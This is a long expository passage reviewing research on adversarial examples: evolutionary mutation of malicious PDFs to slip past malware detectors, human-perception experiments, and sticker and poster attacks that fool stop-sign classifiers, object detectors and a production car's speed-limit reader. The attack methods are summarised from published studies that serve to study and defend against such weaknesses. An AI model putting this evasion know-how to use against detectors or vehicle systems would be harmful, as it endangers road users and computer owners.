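They also disagreed about what makes a classifier easy to attack. The paper suggests that a classifier that makes more errors across all possible inputs should be easier to attack. In a subsection under his own name, Goodfellow replied that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The one-step method used on the panda produces only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but most of those pictures fool an undefended model. He thought designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness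 according to how often they expect attacks. One hardened model would be the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### The Trojan horse and the infected PDF

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, told a security workshop in May 2018 that the general problem behind adversarial examples was thousands of years old. The earliest case in his talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018), was the wooden horse at Troy, which the Trojans classified as a gift although it held an invading army.

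His main modern case was malicious software. Evans and his colleagues tried to get 500 harmful PDF files past malware detectors. They used an evolutionary search, as Nguyen and colleagues had for the school-bus stripes. The search deleted, inserted or replaced parts of a file at random, then opened the result in an isolated copy of Adobe Reader to check that it still did harm. It kept the harmful variants that the detector rated least suspicious and changed them again. Some files needed complicated changes, but for 162 of the 500 a single insertion was enough.

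Evans preferred to define an adversarial example by its behaviour, because an infected file does not have to look like the original, only to do the same damage. He found three faults in the usual definition, which requires the change to be small. Under that definition, every model with a boundary between classes has adversarial examples. The definition also limits the attacker unnaturally, and it counts all examples equally, although some are much easier to find. In one white-box attack on a CIFAR-10 network, finding an example took an average of 82 steps, but the 20 easiest averaged 3.6. Evans wanted defences to start from the adversary's goals and capabilities instead of from particular attacks.

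The PDF case shows why a security researcher might not bring up understanding. The detectors classified files without running them, which explains how a harmful file could get through. Marcus could answer that this is the same problem as in the snowplow example, since such a detector learns what usually accompanies a harmful file, not what makes it harmful. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the security description is more useful for protecting a computer.

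### What attackers do in practice

Ivan Evtimov, who had helped make the stickered stop sign, later examined working systems that had millions of users, with full access to their software. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the usual kind of adversarial example was "not a significant concern" for such systems, and that cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. When the researchers tried adversarial objects on video, the network's answers varied so much from frame to frame that the researchers suggested using the inconsistency to detect attacks.

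The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sums up a similar finding. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Attackers try to evade machine-learning systems by other means. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) discusses several documented cases, some staged by security testers, and describes one real incident as closer to brute force.

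This evidence weakens the popular warnings that hackers will use stickers to fool networks. It has no bearing on whether the networks have concepts, because an attack that bypasses a network doesn't test what the network has learned.

### Failures without an attacker

The critics' worry never depended on attackers. They reply to the security researchers that a system can meet an unusual input, such as an overturned bus, by accident, and that nobody can list its failures beforehand. Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this, writing that learned systems may fail in ways that resemble neither human mistakes nor ordinary software faults, and that test scores won't necessarily reveal these failures.

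Carlini and colleagues give a more exact reason to study attacks even where there is no attacker. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, but a determined attacker might find it quickly. If the attacker finds no failure, that is strong evidence that accidents won't cause one either. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise treats attacks as a practical stand-in for worst-case behaviour in high-stakes uses.

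The same nine researchers, who include Goodfellow and Athalye, thought attacks were about more than security. They noted that an attack can often reduce a network with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, and said that this suggests "a fundamental difference" between how people and machines make decisions. They also remarked in a footnote that few people would profit from harming self-driving cars.

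A successful attack provides much less evidence about accidental errors than a failed one does. In the example with a million versions of each photograph, an operator might work for years without encountering a version that the model misclassifies.

Accidents can nevertheless produce errors as odd as those caused by attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet classifier on photographs with heavy random noise, and it labelled 57% correctly. On copies saved as JPEGs, a format that discards a little detail, it labelled 10% correctly. Its label for one photograph changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%, though a person can hardly tell the two copies apart.

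### Whether weakness under attack predicts ordinary errors

Ford and colleagues argued that attacks and accidents expose the same errors. For a linear classifier, the distance d from a picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

σ is the strength of random noise added to each number in the picture, and μ is the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for 1%. With σ at 0.1 and μ at 1%, d is about 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 picture, noise of that strength typically moves the picture by 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy versions. Doubling d would require the error rate in noise to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

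Real networks roughly followed the formula. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

Training against attacks helped only in part with accidental damage, though it should help if the two kinds of error are so closely related. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network coped better with noise and blur than an ordinary one but worse with fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, it got 55.3% right, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

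Noise and artificial fog alter existing pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models on unaltered photographs from new sources. More accurate models usually do better on any photographs, so the researchers measured how far each model's accuracy on the new ones exceeded what its ordinary accuracy predicted. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the correlation between this measure and robustness to attack was −0.05, which is practically zero.

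The exceptions included two tests on video frames that people can barely tell apart, where adversarially trained models did better than predicted by 6.7 and 4.9 points. Ordinary models still got more frames right on the first test. One adversarially trained model also beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points on paintings, sculptures and other depictions of familiar objects.

In a larger comparison of 326 models, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) finds no statistically significant link between robustness to attack and robustness to either damaged pictures or new kinds of picture. It suggests that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used fewer and older models. It also compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 11 models. The three robustness scores below are relative to each model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

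| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Robustness to damaged pictures | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Robustness to new kinds of picture | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Preference for shape over texture | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The differences for damaged pictures and new kinds of picture were not statistically significant. Adversarial training made the models' preference for shape much more like people's, but this did not clearly improve their results on pictures that nobody had attacked. Another training recipe, tried on 19 models, raised robustness to attack from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered robustness to damaged pictures from 0.50 to 0.06.

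The effect of adversarial training on how well models handle natural changes in the data may depend on the kind of change. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) considers training pictures in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right label. Earlier work had found that adversarial training made models worse when that association no longer held, but this study identifies conditions in which perturbations help.

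A model's weakness under attack is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use, and the critics need other evidence for their claim about unpredictable failures. Taori and colleagues provide some. People do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original test photographs, but all the models did worse on the new ones. Even a model trained with some 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points, close to the 8.6 predicted from its ordinary accuracy. Nobody had altered the new photographs or picked them to be difficult, so they are better evidence of everyday brittleness than the altered panda image.

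## Whether people are fooled too

The critics' argument compares machines with people, but it mostly assumes how people would respond. Marcus wrote, for example, that no healthy human being would mistake a turtle for a rifle, which seems obvious. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have tested how people respond to pictures altered to fool a network, and the results depend a great deal on how long people look and what the experimenter asks them.

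To say that someone has been fooled, an experimenter needs a right answer, which is usually the label that people give the unaltered photograph. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that if an adversarial example were defined as a picture on which a machine disagrees with people, nobody could make one that fools people.

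### A glimpse of a cat

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, relied on transfer. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also added a blurring step before the networks to imitate the eye's poor resolution away from the centre of view. In the main test, each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. A change that large is noticeable on a screen, but someone with time to look would still see the original animal or vegetable.

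The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten flashes of a random black-and-white pattern. They then pressed one of two buttons, for cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. They made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals, but any interference with a picture might cause that. The researchers therefore also tested photographs with the same changes applied upside down, which barely affected the networks. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered photographs than on the originals, and 22 of 35 did worse on them than on the upside-down controls.

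Another part of the experiment used slightly larger changes, of up to 40 steps, and left the right answer out of the choices. A participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the attack's target more than half the time, both here and in the tests with snakes and spiders and with vegetables. Simply spoiling a picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so this is better evidence that people were responding to what the attack had added. The bias showed up in quick answers but was not statistically significant in slow ones.

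The exposure was deliberately short, so that people would make enough mistakes for a small effect to show and signals would have little time to travel back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones. The networks in the experiment had no such feedback, so limiting it in people made the comparison fairer. Elsayed and colleagues reported that the changes generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. They suggested that feedback may protect people. Alternatively, people may have weaknesses of their own that an attack designed on networks without feedback does not find.

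### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, set people a different task. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers". In most of their eight experiments, participants had to work out which answer the machine had given. The pictures included the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues and computer models of objects made by Athalye and colleagues, who also made the turtle. Zhou and Firestone recruited 400 people for the experiment with objects and 200 for each of the others.

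Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data how often people agreed with the machine on average, and the result was much less striking.

| Pictures | What people chose between | Chance | People above chance | Average agreement |
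|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.18% |
| The same 48 | Machine's first and second choices | 50% | 91% | 61.59% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels | 2.08% | 88% | 10.12% |
| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 2.08% | 90% | 9.96% |
| 8 images like television static | 8 images, to match a given label | 12.5% | 81% | 28.97% |
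| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 11.11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in a corner | Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 87% | 73.49% |
| 106 altered objects, each from three angles | Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 83% | 59.55% |

The two columns of results differ most when there are many labels. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the machine on about one picture. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as above chance if they matched it on two or more pictures, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine by that rule. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half or more of the pictures.

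Average agreement was still about five times chance. Part of this agreement came from a few pictures that look like their labels, such as one labelled "chainlink fence". Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

Even perfect agreement would not have meant that the pictures fooled people, because a person can predict a mistake without making it. This is clearest in the experiment with digits, where participants could see which digit each picture showed and had to say which other digit the machine had taken it for. The "What is this?" experiment comes closer to testing whether people were fooled, but they had to pick one of the 48 labels even if they saw only a pattern.

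Zhou and Firestone make a similar point. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and their orange-yellow blob looks like a bagel in the same way. A person can say that a picture only resembles something, but an image classifier has to choose a label from its list. This weakens the critics' argument from the school-bus stripes, since the label "school bus" may mean only that the stripes look more like a school bus than like anything else on the list. But it does not explain why AlexNet was over 99% confident. If many labels fit a picture about equally well, a classifier that judges resemblance well should spread its confidence among them, and people's answers to most of the 48 pictures were widely spread.

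Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each. One used ten of the fooling images with four possible labels for each, so chance agreement was 25%. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some obvious feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the machine had labelled "volcano" were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People had apparently guessed sensibly by ruling out labels that did not fit the colours or curves, which they could do without seeing a volcano in the picture.

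The choice of picture mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had bred several images for each label. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most lifelike images and below chance on the least lifelike, although the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, the researchers made new images that look like static and asked people which of three images matched a given label. People did no better than chance on any of them.

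The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had given the same label. If such images capture something that any good visual system would pick up, people should agree with the networks more often. When the wrong labels were chosen to fit the picture, people agreed with the networks less often than chance. This was a hard test, because the researchers had based those wrong labels on other people's descriptions of the same images. But the networks had chosen their labels with high confidence from all thousand ImageNet labels, including these.

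These results undermine much of the argument that people and networks interpret fooling images similarly. They do not contradict the narrower finding that a network's strange labels are often not arbitrary, because people can see some of what prompted them.

### Subtle changes and longer looks

Most of the pictures Zhou and Firestone used had visible changes. The panda picture is famous because nobody can see the change, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find a gibbon in it even if they had to choose between two labels. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested changes closer to the panda's, of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and gave people as much time as they wanted.

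Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2018 study, and the first experiment, with 38 people and brief flashes, appears to be the one from that study. In the new analysis, errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down controls. In an added test with no time limit, about 50 people sorted the altered photographs of cats and dogs. They misclassified 13.5% of the altered photographs and 8.9% of the controls. Unlimited viewing time therefore does not remove the effect entirely, although the remaining errors might come from changes that happened to cover a part of the animal that helps identify it.

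In three further experiments, people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. Both copies clearly showed the same subject, so the subject could not determine the choice. Random guessing would score 50% in each experiment. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true average across all sizes of change.

| The two copies | Example of the question | People | Choices that matched the attack |
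|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike to the networks, and the same cat made less so | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| Another subject altered towards "cat", and the same change mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Another subject altered towards "cat", and the same subject altered towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 55% to 57% |

The last design is the most convincing. Some people chose which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. At other times they chose which picture in the same pair looked more like the other target, and their choices changed with the question. Always picking the clearer or the more distorted copy could not have produced that change.

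The effect on people was very small. In the last experiment, with changes of 2 steps, people made the choice that the attack predicted 52% of the time. They would get the same score if the alteration decided 4 choices in 100 and they tossed a coin for the rest. A network that played no part in making the changes scored 85.3%, which by the same calculation corresponds to about 71 choices in 100.

The score of 52% also came from participants who knew that both pictures showed an omelette and were asked only which better matched something that neither showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed people single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. The experiments show that human vision registers these changes and that they push people the same way as they push networks. But the effect on people is much weaker than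 the effect on GoogLeNet, which labelled the altered panda a gibbon.

### Pictures made with robust networks

The pictures that affect people most are made with networks trained to resist attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), 119 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said which of nine kinds of animal each one showed, from dogs and cats to crabs and insects. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The researchers had altered the pictures by following the gradient of either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one that had undergone adversarial training.

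The researchers treated each picture as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and measured the size of a change as the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not affect people's ability to recognize a picture. People's answers hardly changed when the ordinary network guided a change of that size, but when the adversarially trained network guided it, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. In a second test, the researchers chose the new animal in advance, and people named it 60% of the time. Blending in a photograph of the new animal up to the same distance had no such effect.

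Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the direction of a change affects a network far more than the size of the change does. Gaziv and colleagues show that this is true of people too, for larger changes. People typically needed a change about twice as large as the networks did for the same effect.

A distance of 30, spread evenly, still changes each number by about 20 steps out of 255, compared with roughly one for the panda. The altered pictures also contain visible features of the new animal, and it is debatable whether someone who calls such a picture a frog is making a mistake. If most people see a frog, the main reason to call it a dog is that it started as a photograph of one. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, writing that anyone who hoped to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than what people see.

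The critics' premise is doubtful whether the people were wrong or right. Either a modest change fooled them, or it altered what the picture showed, in which case an experimenter cannot assume that a change is irrelevant because it is small. Researchers commonly test defences with changes limited to 8 steps out of 255, and these may also alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within that limit which fooled one robust system "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. Standard tests would count all those cases as errors by the machine. This was an informal observation, however, and measuring how common such cases are would require an experiment with a proper sample of viewers.

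The difference between ordinary and robust networks in these experiments fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that standard attacks mostly alter non-robust features. A robust network has learned to ignore many of those, so an attack on it has to change features that people also use.

A network can also keep the right label for too long. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small photographs until they turned into coloured noise, choosing changes that kept a network almost completely confident in the original label. He tested people only in a pilot with five participants, who did worse than the network, but five is far too few to measure the gap. The pictures still show that a stable label is not always a good sign, since a viewer who understood what a horse looks like would at some point stop seeing one in the altered photograph.

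### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, the psychologist who worked with Zhou, has argued that such comparisons can mislead even when the data are sound. In 2020 he applied the distinction between performance (what a person or machine does in a given test) and competence (what it knows or can do). Veerabadran and colleagues summarise his point as being that people and machines with similar knowledge may behave differently because of limits on how they can show it.

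Zhou and Firestone note that a person sees the altered panda image with limited visual acuity and on a screen that may not show the change, while the network receives the pixel values directly. A person may therefore still see a panda because they cannot see the change, and their concept of a panda need not explain this.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) tried to show by experiment that the way people and machines are compared can create an apparent gap between them. They used recordings that a speech-recognition program recognizes as commands but people hear as noise. The recordings are made by removing the features of speech that the program does not use, many of which people rely on. In the earlier research that introduced these recordings, no listener transcribed the hidden words, and the researchers concluded that people could not understand the recordings.

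Lepori and Firestone thought that writing down the words was too demanding a test. People often know more than they can report. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain, for instance, cannot say how a line in front of them is tilted, but answer correctly when they have to choose between horizontal and vertical. Lepori and Firestone therefore set easier tasks in five experiments, with 100 people in each:

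- In the first two, listeners had to tell the hidden speech from closely matched sounds that were not speech. One of these used 54 phrases, each played forwards and backwards.
- In the next two, they had to supply the last word of a familiar saying, such as the one about crying over spilled milk.
- In the last, they had to solve simple sums.

People succeeded at all of these tasks, although they could not easily transcribe the recordings. The earlier test had made people and the program look more different than they were. The program was an older type without a neural network, so the result provides little direct evidence about image classifiers. It does show that people's failure to identify an input is weak evidence that they perceived nothing in common with the machine.

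Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the limits of human eyesight explain much of the difference between human and machine vision. The same search produced some fooling images that people could match to their labels and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second kind relied on details too fine to see. Networks also misclassify objects with changed colours or at unusual angles, such as the overturned school bus. People can see those changes and ignore them. Limited eyesight therefore explains why the panda does not fool people, but not why the turtle does not, since its colouring was visible in every photograph.

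Firestone's distinction also applies to machines. The people who called an altered cat a dog after seeing it for 63 milliseconds knew what cats and dogs are, but the short exposure kept them from using that knowledge. Anyone who accepts this explanation for people's errors has to consider whether a similar limit could explain a network's. One possible limit is that a classifier of that period could pass a picture through its layers only once.

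### Bananas and a crocodile

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) give the strongest defence of the critics' premise in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* They argue that nobody has produced a genuine adversarial example for human vision, and that studies that seem to have done so use the term too loosely.

They illustrate a genuine adversarial example for a network with a photograph of bananas. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5 steps out of 255), they made a ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They believe that no change within that limit would make a person see a crocodile, and call this the crocodile conjecture. To refute it, someone would have to show people the altered bananas in the centre of their view for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and get them to answer "crocodile"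 when the only other choice was "banana".

Wichmann and Geirhos do not count visual illusions as adversarial examples for people, because each illusion depends on a particular arrangement of shapes or a particular viewpoint, whereas an attack on a network works on almost any picture. They exclude ambiguous pictures and pictures that are hard to make out for the same reason. They also exclude the results of Zhou and Firestone, because anticipating a machine's error is different from making the same error.

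Wichmann and Geirhos object that the study by Elsayed and colleagues tested people at the edge of their ability. Participants were right only about 75% of the time on the ordinary photographs, and had to choose between similar things, such as a cabbage and broccoli. The changes to the photographs were also more than ten times the size that the conjecture allows. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these sensible choices for detecting a small effect, but say many readers have wrongly taken the study as proof that people are fooled by adversarial examples.

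Two later experiments each meet some of the proposed conditions, but neither showed people mistaking one object for another under all of them. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the changes within the limit, at 2 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked, but the changes only nudged people's choices between two copies. Gaziv and colleagues got people to name a different animal after 200 milliseconds, but used changes at least seven times the limit.

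Wichmann and Geirhos admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether such pictures exist. An attacker can consult a network's gradient thousands of times and get the same answer to the same picture. A person provides no gradient, gives answers that vary, and is influenced by whatever they saw before. The researchers who tried to fool people had to use changes designed to fool networks, which would reveal only weaknesses that people and networks share. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust networks with human judgments in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses. An experimenter would have great difficulty finding them.

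Besides the lack of a counterexample, the conjecture has support from what researchers know about human vision. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny change to every pixel cannot alter an object's outline much. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not test it directly.

### How much of the premise survives

The experiments do not refute Marcus's remark about the turtle. In the most closely related one, people looked at similarly altered objects and tried to guess a machine's answer. They picked that answer 59.55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. None of the experiments gives reason to think that a person with time to look would mistake the turtle for a rifle or the panda for a gibbon.

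The premise that irrelevant changes don't affect people is false as a general rule. Changes that look like meaningless noise shift people's choices slightly in the direction that networks predict, and some of those shifts become mistakes when people see the image only briefly. Critics can still say that ordinary networks switch from the right label to a wrong one after changes that barely affect people's answers. The difference is large even when people see a picture for only 63 milliseconds, which may be the fairest comparison with a network that processes it once. In that experiment, people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points, while the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that hadn't been used to create them.

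The critics' argument also requires this difference to come from people's grasp of concepts, and the experiments did not isolate that cause. Veerabadran and colleagues list four likely reasons why people resist better: they learn from much richer experience than photographs alone, use sight for more than naming things, perceive depth and separate objects, and have feedback connections in their brains. The researchers cite studies for each reason in which giving networks something similar made them harder to fool. Perceiving depth and separate objects is close to the knowledge of the physical world that Marcus and Mitchell thought machines lacked. But feedback connections are a kind of wiring, which a network could have without understanding concepts any better.

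## Whether the stickered stop sign fools a car

The stop sign did more than the other famous images to link adversarial examples with physical danger. A car that reads "Stop" as "Speed Limit 45" could drive into a busy junction, whereas mistaking a panda for a gibbon harms nobody. The experiment used a real stop sign, real stickers and a moving car, but the car only carried the camera. Other researchers have since tried similar attacks on production cars. Most attempts to hide a sign failed, but attempts to make a car report a false sign have been more successful.

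### What the stickers fooled

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), published at a conference in 2018, used a network that the researchers had built themselves. It had three convolutional layers, which detect small patterns across a picture, and a final layer that turned the results into a label. They trained it on the 17 most common of the 47 sign types in a US collection, and it labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) said that the network had learned from only about 4,500 signs and that the classifiers in real cars would probably be more robust.

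The attack was white-box. To design the stickers, the researchers looked for the change δ that made this sum as small as possible:

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E over x of J(f(x + T(M · δ)), "Speed Limit 45")

M is a mask that confines the change to the areas the stickers will cover, and λ sets how heavily to penalise a large change. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, which the researchers adapted from the work on patterned glasses. Each x is a photograph of a stop sign, and T tilts and resizes the stickers to match the sign in that photograph. J is low when the network f gives "Speed Limit 45" a high score, and E averages J over all the photographs. The method resembles the one used to make the turtle, but it used photographs of real signs, taken from various distances and angles, as well as simulated changes.

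To position the mask, the researchers first ran the calculation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the change in a few places. They then put the stickers where the network proved most sensitive and shaped them to look like ordinary vandalism.

The researchers tested a poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a slightly faded stop sign, stickers that spelled LOVE and HATE, and a set of black and white rectangles. They also designed rectangles to make another network, which they had trained mainly on German signs, classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80".

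| Change to the stop sign | Network trained on | Photographs given the target label | Video frames given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| LOVE and HATE stickers | US signs | 66.67% | No result given |
| Black and white rectangles | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangles | Mainly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The 100% for the rectangles means 15 out of 15 photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. The network's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" averaged 62% and never passed 79%, compared with 99.3% for the gibbon. A car that ignored labels below 80% confidence would not have sped up, but it would also have missed the stop sign. With the LOVE and HATE stickers, the network labelled ten photographs "Speed Limit 45", four "Stop" and one "Yield". The four photographs it labelled correctly were all taken from 10 feet away or less.

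For the video, a smartphone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it. The researchers tested every tenth frame and cropped each one to the sign by hand, so the network never had to find a sign in a street. How tightly they cropped affected the results to some extent. With looser crops, the rectangles produced "Speed Limit 45" 70% of the time on average, and some wrong label 90% of the time.

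The study did not test any car's own sign-recognition system. Yet Schneier's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) introduced it as an attack on the algorithms of self-driving cars. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* later stated that the stickers had set an automated car in motion, which did not happen in the experiment.

### The dispute over detectors

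A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs a detector to find the sign as well as label it. A group at the University of Illinois had already argued that it would be hard to fool a detector with adversarial signs, and OpenAI had responded with its picture of a cat that fooled a classifier at many sizes. In October 2017 the Illinois group tested the new stop signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues), running two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

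Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained much of the difference. A neat crop makes distant and near signs look much alike and always puts the stickers in the same place. A detector draws its own box around the sign, usually a little off-centre, so the stickers' position within the box varies. The sticker team's networks also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker needs to change fewer pixels. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

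These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but Lu and colleagues tested only transfer. They showed that the patterns the sticker team had calculated for one small network did not work on two very different systems. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Within about two months both groups had done so. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) altered stop signs in recorded video so that Faster R-CNN missed them or labelled them as something else, such as a kite. A tiny change was enough for a single picture, but a pattern that worked throughout a video had to be large and obvious. They printed three such patterns and drove past them. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The most extreme one worked better, though they suspected that the tree behind it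 had helped by reducing the contrast.

The sticker team first answered in a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They agreed that detectors were harder to fool, but presented new stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO for most of a video. In a blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), the team added that the systems detected the sign only from 3 or 4 feet away, too late for a car to brake.

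*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the full results. The researchers attacked a version of YOLO that divides a picture into 361 squares and predicts five possible boxes for each, so 1,805 boxes might contain a stop sign. The attack repeatedly lowered the highest stop-sign score among them until no box scored high enough for YOLO to report a sign. The researchers also varied the sign's size and position in the scene during the calculation, which answered the Illinois group's point about off-centre boxes.

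| Change to the sign, calculated for YOLO | Detector tested | Frames with the sign missed, indoors | Frames with the sign missed, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The attacks worked from up to 30 feet away, a distance a car at 30 mph covers in about 0.7 seconds. To stop in time, the car would need to recognize the sign from much farther away, and the figures don't show whether it would have. The researchers left tests on moving and autonomous vehicles to others.

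The new attack hid the stop sign from the system, whereas the famous 2017 stickers caused it to be misread as a speed limit sign. Both errors are dangerous, but a hidden sign is more like a missing one, which designers must allow for anyway.

*ShapeShifter* (2018), by a separate team, attacked the detector Faster R-CNN with changes that a person would probably notice but not be misled by. More usefully for the critics, the paper also shows ordinary photographs of stop signs that the detector got wrong, though nobody had designed the signs to fool it. Some had graffiti, some were in other languages and some were partly hidden by the weather.

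### Speed limits on real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) claims to report the first test on a production car's sign reader. The team worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics. They used speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time could not recognise any other kind. Most cars therefore had no stop-sign reader that stickers could fool.

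Morgulis and colleagues had no access to the car's software, so they relied on transfer. They used their own classifiers to generate about 1,500 altered signs, showed them on a television, and filmed the screen from different distances and angles. A different classifier then labelled the pictures. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the positions where it labelled the original correctly, and the team printed a selection of these at full size. All the changes were in shades of grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage.

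On a test track in the Negev desert, the car passed the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and those did so on almost every lap. The team had expected fewer than 5% of its attacks to transfer, but the 40% covers only signs that had passed the selection, including some that caused an unplanned fault in which the system froze for about a minute.

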